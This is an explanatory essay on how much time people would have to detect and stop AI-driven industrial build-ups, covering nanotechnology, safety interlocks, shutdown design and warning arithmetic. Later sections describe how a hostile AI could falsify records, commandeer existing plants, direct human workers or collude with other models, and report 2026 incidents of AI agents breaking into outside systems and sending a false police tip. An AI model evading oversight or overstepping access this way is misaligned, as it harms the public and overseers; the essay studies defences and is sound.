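All these calculations assume Drexler's million movements a second, and laboratories are far slower. In an experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI system moved molecules one at a time to build a structure with chosen electronic properties. This took more than 25 hours, according to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026). One of Drexler's arms would make 90 billion movements in 25 hours. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes the aim as building custom materials with atomic precision, so the experiment was not a test of speed.

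Drexler's approach also requires machines to form chemical bonds by pressing molecules together in exact positions, a process called *mechanosynthesis*. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed its history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Freitas, Merkle and others had planned for commercial molecular factories by 2030. The only experimental team in their collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface before switching to silicon. titotal called the diamond research "fairly dead" and guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

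Cowie, Deimert and colleagues have since placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and built carbon chains step by step (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reports adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it. These results show that controlled mechanosynthesis with carbon is possible, but they are still very far from a machine that could build its own arms, computer and power supply.

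Some critics think the obstacles are more basic. In *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), the blogger bhauth argues that microscopic parts would stick together without water between them, but that in water, heat would jostle a rigid arm too much for it to place molecules. According to bhauth, a machine that solved these problems would need flexible molecules like the enzymes in living cells, and so would be a cell with some redundant machinery. Commenters replied that some simulated tools for placing carbon look nothing like enzymes, and that bhauth treats each problem separately when a designer could change several things at once. bhauth's argument is strongest against machines that have to work in open air or water, because the silicon experiments only show that rigid tools can place atoms on a carefully prepared surface.

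AI could speed up this research. Commenting on titotal's article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, wrote that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligent AIs could develop such machines within a few years. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful molecular factory, but only about 5% that it would use diamond. titotal replied that experiments would limit how fast the work could go, because laboratory staff work at human speed and automating the laboratory would take years. The Oak Ridge experiment suggests that this automation has begun, at least for moving the molecules, but preparing samples, building equipment and finding out why an experiment failed still take time.

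Drexler now emphasises a route that starts with biology. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he points to AI systems that design proteins and notes that building precise structures doesn't require picking up individual atoms. The British research agency ARIA is spending £50 million on a related programme, *Universal Fabricators*, which funds 11 teams that use proteins as tools to assemble advanced materials. Machines that relied on proteins would probably work at speeds closer to those of bacteria than to Freitas's 100 seconds.

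Theory has not settled the question. The US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposals in 2006, and Drexler describes its recommendations as favourable. But according to the encyclopaedia article *Molecular assembler*, the council found that the complexity such manufacturing could eventually achieve "cannot be predicted with confidence".

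## How long people have to stop a machine or a plant

Freitas's critics pointed out that detecting a danger does not stop it. Whether people can stop it depends on how much time they have left, and engineers can often calculate that time for ordinary machines and plants.

### A window that can be negative

The intervention window is the result of a subtraction:

intervention window = time to harm − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act).

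The time to act includes the time the stopping action needs to take effect. If people need more time than they have, the harm happens before they can stop it, even if everyone does their job perfectly.

Suppose the hand of a Franka arm is moving at 1.3 m/s towards a person 0.3 m away. It arrives in 0.23 s. People take about 0.3 s to react to something they see, so the hand would arrive about 0.07 s before anyone could start to reach for a stop button. At 0.1 m/s the hand would take 3 s. Reacting would take 0.3 s of that, pressing the button 1 s and braking 0.2 s, which would leave 1.5 s.

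The window can be negative even when detection and decision are instant. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when an obstacle appears 45 m ahead, 1.6 s away. Brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s² need 48 m to stop it, so they would have to take hold while the obstacle was still 1.7 s away. Even a driver with no reaction time would hit the obstacle, but at about 26 km/h, compared with 96 km/h for a driver who took 1.5 s to brake. A quick response can therefore be worth having even when the window is negative.

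As with Freitas's machines, earlier detection helps most when the harm develops slowly. An error with a divergence rate of *p* per second grows tenfold in 2.3/*p* seconds, so a sensor ten times as sensitive detects it that much sooner. This gains 0.4 s for the X-29, where *p* is 6 per second, and more than three days for a process that doubles once a day.

### From milliseconds to days

Damage to industrial equipment can take anywhere from seconds to days. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014) write in *CPS* that a chemical reactor can burst within minutes, while burning out a motor or heating a water tank takes hours and wrecking centrifuges takes days. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refineries, describes how pipes can overheat within seconds or minutes when a water spray that cools steam fails.

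The table puts these examples on one scale. The figures for the robot, aircraft, car and water tank are simple calculations.

| System | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand at 1.3 m/s | It crosses a 10 mm gap | 8 ms |
| X-29 without its controller | An error in pitch grows tenfold | 0.4 s |
| Car at 100 km/h | It covers 45 m | 1.6 s |
| Refinery steam pipe | It overheats after its cooling fails | Seconds to minutes |
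| Spanish and Portuguese power grid | It collapses | About 90 s |
| Krotofil and colleagues' simulated chemical plant | One false signal forces a shutdown | 39 minutes to 22 hours |
| Town water tank holding 5,000 m³ | It runs dry at 500 m³ an hour | 10 hours |
| Centrifuges | They break | Days |

Even a very large system like a power grid can fail quickly. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A timeline by EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, shows generators with a combined output of 2.2 GW disconnecting within 20 seconds.

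The grid's frequency had shifted by about 0.05 Hz a few minutes earlier, which may have been a warning. But EPRI lists several possible causes, including a routine change between trading periods on the electricity market, so an operator who noticed the shift would still have had to work out whether it mattered.

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the official investigation blamed a combination of factors, including the system's inability to control excessive voltages. Once the generators had started to disconnect, only automatic equipment could have acted in time. People would have had to act earlier, by keeping the grid further from its limits. According to Digital Substation, recovery took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, about 640 times as long as the collapse.

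### Simulated chemical plants

People can have much more time to stop a chemical plant, but how much depends on which part fails. *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems* (Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2009) tested this on a computer model of a reactor that normally runs at a pressure of about 2,700 kPa and is unsafe above 3,000 kPa. Each run simulated 40 hours of operation, with false readings or commands from hour 10 to hour 30.

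Many of the faults never made the reactor unsafe. In one case the pressure rose to 2,900 kPa and stopped there, because a second control loop reduced the flow into the reactor. In another, a false reading from a single instrument pushed the pressure over the limit, but this took about 20 hours. Huang and colleagues judged that long enough for operators to notice something unusual and respond. (Their conclusion calls the same case rapid, which is hard to reconcile with 20 hours.)

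Other faults took the reactor over the limit sooner, and the fastest individual fault was a single false command. Two kinds of interference that did little harm separately also took it over the limit in what the paper calls "a fairly short time" when they occurred together. The 20 hours therefore apply to one fault and are a poor guide to the reactor as a whole.

Suppose operators need two hours to notice a problem, one hour to diagnose it and half an hour to shut the reactor down. If the fault takes 20 hours to cause harm, they have 16.5 hours to spare, but if it takes only one hour, they are 2.5 hours too late.

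Even the 20 hours are useful only if someone notices that something is wrong. A false reading can make the control-room display look normal while the pressure rises, so operators need a second instrument that doesn't depend on the first. The second instrument matters more if the controller itself is the problem, since it could falsify everything it reports.

Krotofil and colleagues used a larger model, based on a real plant with five main units. They froze one sensor signal at a time and measured how long the plant took to reach a limit that forces a shutdown. The times, averaged over 50 runs, ranged from 39 minutes to more than 22 hours. Of the 22 cases with a reported time, six took less than two hours, and the median was about four hours. Some signals never caused a shutdown.

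These times assume the fault begins at the worst possible moment. The researchers could identify that moment only afterwards, so most real cases would take longer. The plant also lasted longer when it was running steadily, and for several signals the time to shutdown more than doubled. The researchers stress that the results hold only for this plant with these controllers. They also warn that someone who knew a plant well might bring it down within minutes, before its operators could respond.

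A forced shutdown is a safety measure. If the plant's separate safety system works, it shuts the plant down and the owner loses production. An accident follows only if that system fails too.

### How long engineers allow an operator

The *process safety time* is the time between a failure and the dangerous event that follows if no safety system acts. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, take this definition from the international standard IEC 61511. To check an alarm, they start the clock when the alarm sounds and estimate the time as

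(dangerous value − alarm setting) / rate of change.

One example is a gas compressor that normally runs at 62 °C, has an alarm at 80 °C and must stay below 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 8 °C a minute, the operator would have five minutes between the alarm and the limit. Setting the alarm at 70 °C would add only 75 seconds and probably cause more false alarms.

Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a plant that processes xylene, a petroleum product. In all three, the time from alarm to danger was well below the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes that operators should have to answer a safety alarm, according to the 2007 edition of the industry guidance EEMUA 191. They concluded that the alarms could not count as protection. The association of industrial equipment users that publishes the guidance has since released a fourth edition, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance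 on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

Nuclear regulators use a similar figure. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) compares this with two international rules:

- The association of western European nuclear regulators also uses 30 minutes, but counts from the start of the fault. ONR counts from the moment the operator becomes aware of it.
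- The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

These are cautious design figures. A trained operator can often press the right button within a minute, but the rules allow for a bad case in which several alarms sound together and nobody yet understands why. ONR accepts that simpler facilities may justify a shorter time. When it estimates how likely an accident is, it uses realistic response times instead of a fixed 30 minutes.

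In Krotofil and colleagues' fastest case, the plant reached its limit in 39 minutes. An operator would have the full 30 minutes only if the alarm sounded within the first nine minutes.

Designers don't rely heavily on a person to stop a process, even when there is enough time. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve as one safety function. In the guidance's lower category, a company can claim that this whole chain reduces a risk by a factor of at most ten, so it must assume the chain fails at least one time in ten. To claim more, the company has to meet the stricter standard for safety systems.

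Automatic systems are faster but still need time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should finish within half the process safety time. For the compressor with five minutes to spare, that is two and a half minutes. Some of that time is spent moving hardware. According to PTQ, a shutdown valve takes roughly a second per inch of diameter, so a 20-inch valve needs about 20 seconds to move, however quickly the computer responds.

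AI could shorten the time an operator needs to respond by diagnosing a fault and recommending what to do. If this cut the operator's task from 30 minutes to five, operators could act in time in many cases where they now can't. But they would have little time to check the diagnosis. That trade-off is reasonable when a pump fails, but not when the AI giving the advice may have caused the fault.

### Keeping people out of reach

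When a machine can hurt someone within a second, designers can use distance to create time. A common arrangement is a *light curtain*, a row of light beams that stops the machine when a hand or body breaks one. The curtain has to be far enough from the danger that the machine stops before the person gets there. For many years the standard formula was

*S* = *KT* + *C*.

*S* is the minimum distance, *K* the speed at which the person approaches, and *T* the time from when the beam is broken until the machine is safe. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. The 2024 edition of the standard, ISO 13855, replaced *C* with two terms, one for reach and one for other factors such as measurement error and worn brakes. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives *K* as 2,000 mm/s for a hand and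 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the hand speed gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may use the walking speed instead, but the distance must then be at least 500 mm.

Suppose the curtain and its electronics respond in 0.05 s, the machine stops in 0.20 s and the designer adds 0.02 s for tolerance, so *T* is 0.27 s. If the two extra terms total 100 mm, the distance at hand speed is 2,000 × 0.27 + 100 = 640 mm. Because that is above 500 mm, the designer can recalculate with the walking speed, which gives 532 mm.

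Electronics that responded instantly would reduce the distance only to the 500 mm minimum. If the machine took twice as long to stop, the distance would grow by 320 mm, to 852 mm. A worker who loads the machine by hand would then lose 0.4 s per part by walking the extra distance each way.

The new edition also covers machines that move around, for which the distance must include how far the machine travels before it stops. A mobile robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, responds in 0.1 s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 0.6 s and 0.53 m to stop, and a person walks 0.96 m in that time. With the same 100 mm allowance, the robot must begin to respond when the person is 1.6 m away. At 3 m/s the distance is 3.7 m, so doubling the speed multiplies the area that must stay clear by more than five.

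The formula protects people only when its assumptions hold. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) covers people aged 14 and over and excludes anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine.

### Speed and force caps for robots

Some robots have to work within reach of people, so distance alone can't protect those people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition of safety standard ISO 10218, divides industrial robots into two classes. IDEC, which makes safety switches, explains that the class depends on a robot's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. Weak robots that pose little danger have lighter requirements, and most others are in the stricter class.

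The edition also absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, lists three methods. In *hand-guided control*, a person leads the robot by hand. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops as that person gets closer. *Power and force limiting* restricts how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone.

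A speed cap gives people more time to react and makes a collision milder. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 limited a robot to 250 mm/s while someone programmed it at close range. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the robot-control company KEBA, reports that the 2025 edition changed how robots handle speed in this mode. At 250 mm/s, the hand in the first example would take 1.2 s to cover 0.3 m instead of 0.23 s, and would carry a 27th of the energy. But a 1 m move would take 4 s, compared with 0.70 s for a machine that accelerates at 10 m/s² up to 2 m/s.

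How much output a factory loses depends on how often people come near its robots. Suppose a robot has to work at a fifth of its normal speed whenever someone is close. It loses 8% of its output if someone is close 10% of the time, and 80% if someone is always close. A factory with no people loses nothing, so rules of this kind would barely slow an automated expansion. They also don't help people outside the factory stop what it is making.

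### Rate limiters

The rate limits that caused the Gripen's trouble came from weak actuators. Engineers can also add a *rate limiter* on purpose, so that a sudden command takes effect gradually.

Suppose a valve is half open and becomes dangerous at 80% open. If a limiter lets it open by only one percentage point a minute, even the worst command takes 30 minutes to reach that point, which is about the time that safety rules allow an operator to respond. If output is proportional to the valve opening, going from half to full production takes 50 minutes and loses the equivalent of 12.5 minutes of full output. If the plant does this once a day, it loses less than 1% of its production.

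The limiter should slow movement only in the dangerous direction. If the valve also closed at one point a minute, the operator could not reverse the mistake quickly. A valve that opens slowly and shuts fast works only when closing is always safe. An unstable aircraft has no direction that is always safe, because its control surfaces must move quickly both ways to keep it level. A limiter on those surfaces could cause the kind of loss of control that Stein simulated for the X-29.

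### Limits that software cannot change

A limiter that runs inside the main controller protects against operator mistakes. It gives little protection against an attacker who has taken over the controller, or an AI that runs the controller and works against its owners, because either could change the limit.

For this reason, chemical plants have a separate safety system. Akintoye and Harrow describe it as the third layer of protection, after the ordinary controller and the alarms, with its own sensors, logic and valves. An *interlock* is a simple device of this kind that blocks an action unless a condition holds, such as a switch that stops a machine from starting while its door is open. ONR expects more of nuclear plants, where operators may start a safety system but must not be able to cancel a correct safety action once it has begun.

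Separate safety equipment can still fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding while a tank filled. An independent switch should have shut off the flow, but it failed too, and the fuel overflowed and exploded.

The value of having several layers depends on their independence. If two layers each fail one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a shared cause also disables both one time in 1,000, they fail together about one time in 900. Stein points out that three identical channels in an aircraft's computers can outvote one broken processor, but a design error in their software affects all three at once. Altered software would likewise make all three issue the same wrong command. The Airbus A320 therefore uses two brands of processor, with programs that different teams wrote in different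 languages.

Physical limits are even harder to defeat. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, a narrow pipe restricts the flow, and a small motor can produce only so much torque. No command can change these limits, so they keep working even if every computer in the plant is under hostile control. To change one, someone has to go to the machine and replace the part.

That protection weakens if the AI also controls robots that can do the replacing. A locked cabinet that only people can open, or a sensor that reports tampering over a separate line, would help. An AI that designs new machines could also leave the limit out, so people would have to inspect those as well as the old ones. Many safety systems are networked computers, and Krotofil and colleagues consider an attacker who disables the safety system too. OEM Magazine notes that the 2025 robot standard added cybersecurity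 requirements.

Fixed limits on force or speed reduce output even when nothing is wrong, and they can slow an expansion a little without giving a bystander any useful time. Halving a motor's force makes an acceleration-limited move take 41% longer, so the machine produces 29% less and its owner needs 41% more machines for the same output. In the growth model used earlier, halving the speed of every machine limited by motion lengthened the doubling time from 1.22 to 1.45 years. Halving the speed of the Franka hand would give a person 0.46 s instead of 0.23 s, which is still too short to press a button.

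Interlocks cost little until they stop the plant. The safety consultancy exida estimates in *Saved by the Bell* (2009) that a safety shutdown at an oil refinery can easily cost more than $1 million an hour. At that rate, a false alarm that closed the refinery for a day would cost at least $24 million, which gives managers a strong reason to bypass a troublesome interlock. Designers can avoid many false shutdowns by requiring two of three sensors to agree.

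### Why switching off is not always safe

Cutting the power leaves a conveyor belt in a safe state but would have endangered an X-29 aircraft in flight. Many machines fall between these two cases, and their designers have to decide in advance what a safe stopped state is and how the machine will reach it.

A humanoid robot that loses power while standing will fall over. If its mass is concentrated 1 m above the ground and it starts with a lean of one degree, it reaches 30 degrees in about 1.3 s. A stop button that cuts the power immediately could drop the robot on the person who pressed it. A better stop would give the robot a second or two to kneel, then cut the power. But the robot's software then controls the stop, so if the main software is the problem, a separate, simpler controller has to bring the robot down. The X-29's analogue backups were controllers of this kind, with different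 hardware and very basic control rules.

A robot arm is easier to make safe. Springs can apply the brakes whenever electric power isn't holding them off, so a power cut locks the joints. But a locked arm can keep someone pinned against a wall, so people also need a way to release the brakes by hand.

In a chemical plant, cutting all power could stop the cooling pumps while a reaction is still producing heat. Designers therefore choose the position each valve takes when it loses power. One spring might close the fuel valve while another opens the cooling valve.

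Nuclear reactors also keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and about 0.5% a day later. A day after shutdown, a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power still produces about 15 MW and needs cooling. ONR expects the safety system to hold enough water to work without an operator for the first 30 minutes. Shutting down the reaction also has to be safe from every state the plant might reach. It was not safe at Chernobyl, where lowering the control rods strengthened the reaction at first.

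Stopping one machine safely can create a problem elsewhere. A power station that disconnects from a troubled grid protects its own equipment, but the grid loses the station's output and its help in controlling the voltage. If many stations do this at once, the grid can collapse. Anyone who wants to be able to switch off a large network of AI-controlled machines would therefore need to plan the order in which its parts stop, and to keep essential services such as water and electricity running without it.

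The safest state can also change during a job, so the danger of switching a machine off can depend on the minute it happens. Stein explains that an A320 that loses its electronic controls while cruising can keep flying, and its pilots can land it with a simple mechanical system. The same failure just before an automatic landing could be catastrophic.

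## Would people notice and stop a build-up in time?

A growing stock of machines takes much longer to become dangerous than a moving robot arm, which can reach a person before they can react. People may therefore have time to notice the build-up, agree on a response and carry it out. How much time they have depends mainly on how fast the stock doubles and how early someone notices it.

### The arithmetic of early warning

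Suppose a stock of machines becomes dangerous at a certain size, and people notice it at a fraction *q* of that size. It still has to double log₂(1/*q*) times. If each doubling takes a time *T*, the time left is

*T* log₂(1/*q*).

A build-up that has reached 1% of the dangerous size has 6.6 doublings left. The doubling times in the table are roughly those of Binder's automated economy, a rat population, a fruit fly population and Freitas's hypothetical replicators.

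| Doubling time | Noticed at 10% | Noticed at 1% | Noticed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Six weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Two days | 6.6 days | 13 days | 20 days |
| 100 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 11 minutes | 17 minutes |

Nobody knows how large a build-up has to be before it is dangerous. If the dangerous size is a tenth of what people assume, a build-up will reach it about 3.3 doublings sooner than they expect. They would lose the same amount of warning if the smallest build-up they could detect were ten times larger.

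If the stock doubles every *T* and people need a time *R* to respond, they have to notice it by the time it reaches 2^(−*R*/*T*) of the dangerous size. If they need a year, that threshold is half the dangerous size when the stock doubles yearly, and 0.25% when it doubles every six weeks. When it doubles every two days, the threshold is one part in 10⁵⁵, which is less than one atom even if the dangerous size is the mass of the Earth.

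People have less time to respond if growth speeds up. Suppose the stock is doubling once a year when people notice it at 1%. At a constant growth rate, they would have 6.6 years. At the slow end of Forethought's range, where the growth rate doubles with every five doublings of the stock, they have 4.3 years. At the fast end, where the growth rate doubles with every doubling of the stock, they have only 1.4. Early detection adds more time when growth is speeding up, because the early doublings are the slowest. At the slow end of the range, noticing the stock at 0.1% instead of 1% adds 4.2 years, compared with 3.3 at a constant growth rate.

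### What a build-up cannot easily hide

A large industrial expansion uses electricity, gives off heat, takes up land and needs materials from suppliers. Each of these leaves evidence with people who already keep records.

| Sign | Who could see it | How it could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Power demand | Grid operators and electricity suppliers | Generators on the site, or a connection approved for another purpose |
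| Heat | Agencies and companies with infrared satellites | Many small sites, or cooling water that carries the heat away |
| Construction | Planning authorities, inspectors, neighbours and satellite-imaging companies | Existing buildings, or a government that keeps the project secret |
| Purchases | Suppliers, banks, customs offices and export-control agencies | Many buyers who each order a little |

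People monitoring power demand would see a whole economy expanding but could easily miss a robot fleet. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years, which any grid operator would notice. But ten million humanoid robots that use 100 W each need only 1 GW, about the output of one large power station. The mines, chip plants and factories that supply them would use far more, though these could be spread over many countries.

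Heat from a build-up, like heat from Freitas's replicators, is easy to see only when it is concentrated. A site that uses 1 GW within one square kilometre gives off 1,000 W per square metre, about the strength of midday sunlight, but the same heat spread over 100 square kilometres is only 10 W per square metre.

Most of these observers are checking for things other than a build-up. A grid operator checks whether the lines can carry a new load, and a planning officer checks noise and traffic. Neither has much reason to ask what a factory's products will be used for. A build-up can also be hard to tell apart from ordinary growth. If a region uses 10 GW and its demand normally rises by 5% a year, a factory that draws 50 MW accounts for only a tenth of one year's increase. To recognise a build-up, someone would have to combine the electricity, building and purchase records and know what normal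 growth looks like.

An AI that runs the computers holding these records could falsify them, so people would also need satellite photographs and visits by inspectors.

### Seeing it and carrying on

People may notice the growth and not want to stop it. At 1% of the dangerous size, a build-up may consist of legal factories with willing customers. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand would last through several doublings. Forethought adds that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease. A government that closed such factories would need to show that the danger outweighed these benefits when little harm had yet occurred.

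Rivalry also makes a build-up harder to stop. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and that if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing the technology, and Binder concludes that some country would accept it.

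Faster growth gives people less warning of a build-up and also puts whoever pauses first further behind. If two rivals are equal in size and one pauses for a time *t* while the other keeps growing, the other ends up 2^(*t*/*T*) times as large, where *T* is the doubling time. A three-month pause leaves the rival 19% larger if industry doubles yearly, but four and a half times as large if it doubles every six weeks.

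If both sides pause together, neither falls behind. Each would have to check that the other had paused, which is easier with large factories and power stations than with software. Binder's argument is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban. A pause of a few months needs agreement only from the countries that could build up quickly in that time, though secret sites could still undermine it.

Waiting may also weaken the people who would object. Governments have long needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. Automated factories and weapons would reduce that need, so a public that recognised the danger only in the last few doublings might have less power to stop it.

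### How long it took to notice in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to find out what an AI has done. In June an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

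| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

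More than half of the 92 days had passed when OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the agency 29 days later by writing to an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The agency confirmed the weakness four days after that, and the prime minister's office heard about it another four days later.

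OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

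A smaller case took almost as long to come to light. On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which kept it from doing harm in the meantime.

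Companies can also miss evidence in their own files. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began to search its own records for break-ins only after that disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins by Claude models. The scan missed a fourth, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts that staff found only in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious.

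### What carries over to factories

All of these acts took place in software, where a break-in can be over within hours, and nobody outside the companies was looking for one. A physical build-up should be easier to detect because a factory stays in place for years, and builders, suppliers and neighbours all see some of it.

The delays after discovery are more likely to apply to a physical build-up too. OpenAI's 29 days and the government's nine days came from people making decisions, messages waiting to be read and news moving up the chain of command, which would take about as long if the news were about a factory. The 2026 figures may be too optimistic, because they come only from incidents that someone eventually found. An AI trying to hide a build-up would be harder to catch.

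The shorter the doubling time, the more such a lag matters. In 92 days, a stock that doubles yearly grows by only 19%. A stock that doubles every six weeks grows more than fourfold in that time, which is a third of its 40 weeks of warning. If a stock doubled every two days, the nine days that the news took to travel within the Australian government would be two thirds of the warning time.

### Routes that need no new machines

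The arithmetic so far assumes that an AI has to build what it needs. If the people or machines it needs already exist, *q* is 1 from the start, and the formula gives no warning time.

An AI could direct people. Forethought describes workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise each of them while they work. The AI could also coordinate many people on a complicated project and adjust the plan as it progresses. Forethought presents this as a way to raise output, but it would also give a hostile AI a workforce without any new robots.

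A scheme that relies on thousands of workers can proceed only at human speed, and each worker is a potential witness who can talk to the others, refuse to help or call the police. But each may see only an ordinary delivery or repair, with nothing to suggest the project's purpose.

An AI could also take over existing equipment, which would be fast but would limit it to what those machines can do. Factories use more than four million industrial robots and a great deal of other computer-controlled machinery. The break-ins of 2026 show that AI agents can enter outside systems without anyone intending it, although controlling a factory would take much more than breaking into a website. A welding robot bolted to the floor can do little except weld car bodies, and it stops when nobody supplies it with parts. Equipment with independent interlocks is harder to misuse.

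Some harm requires no machinery beyond computers. Sandberg describes how the price of oil jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur war, fought 40 years earlier. Trading programs apparently mistook it for current news. Checking would have taken too long in a market where speed is profitable, and once the price was moving, trading on the true information alone made no sense. An AI that spread false reports, moved money or disabled computer networks could do great damage before any physical build-up.

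On all these routes, physical limits slow only the last step. An AI could spend years building a dangerous chemical reactor, or it could take over an existing one. After a takeover, operators would still have about 20 hours while the pressure rose in the slow fault that Huang and colleagues simulated, but there would be no years of construction during which someone might notice. Monitoring new factories does not protect against takeovers, so existing equipment needs separate defences.

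### Cybernetic gaps

Sandberg uses the term *cybernetic gap* for the growing difference in speed between computation and the people or institutions that are supposed to control it. For example, if a distant province of an empire can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, the capital has lost control of the province, however strong those troops are. Empires dealt with this by giving local governors the power to respond.

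A regulator that falls too far behind can do more harm than good, as delay can in a feedback loop. Sandberg also describes losses of control that a faster regulator would not prevent. Each part of a system may work well while the system as a whole does not, or the parts may run at such different speeds that they can't act together when necessary.

Competition widens the gap. In what Sandberg calls "fastest takes all" contests, speed matters more than quality, so competitors neglect quality and safety. In share trading, estimates of the value of a one-millisecond lead range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The slowest participant limits the speed of any interaction, so owners of fast systems have a reason to connect them to one another and keep people out.

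Oversight of a factory could erode in the same way. Suppose an AI manager places 10,000 orders a day, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. A company that checks only 1% needs about one person and receives its parts sooner. If its competitors do the same, the industry ends up with almost no human review, even if every human manager would have preferred more.

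Sandberg also cites a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The race tends to produce an unsafe system, and the danger grows when the teams know each other's progress. So although satellite images of a rival's new factories could support an agreement to pause, they could make everyone hurry if there is no agreement.

Sandberg's paper is conceptual and does not measure any of these effects. Its most detailed examples come from finance, where a trade takes milliseconds and nothing heavy has to move. A factory that takes a year to build gives people plenty of time to discuss it. The gap is more likely to appear in the thousands of small decisions that go into it, such as orders, designs and software changes.

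AI can also help people keep up. In Anthropic's large search, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. But this search examined events after they had happened. It also relied on a Claude model to report on other Claude models, so people who feared their AI systems were working together against them would need some other way to check.

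### What a few months are worth

A delay can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee control. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Sandberg distinguishes changes by their speed. A slow change leaves time for careful debate, and a very fast one is over before any human decision can matter. At speeds in between, people have no time to work out a new policy but can carry out one they prepared earlier. Physical limits that stretched a crisis from days to months could slow it enough for human decisions to matter.

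In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that the less time there is between the first serious warnings and the arrival of very capable AI systems, the less those warnings can influence research and decisions.

Even a modest slowdown can decide the outcome when the margin is small. Suppose a build-up doubles every six weeks, people notice it at 1% of the dangerous size, and they need a year to respond. It reaches the dangerous size in 40 weeks, 12 weeks before they can stop it. If construction lags stretch the doubling time to eight weeks, they have 53 weeks, one more than they need. Preparing would gain them more, since a plan that cut the response to six months would leave 14 weeks to spare even without the slowdown.

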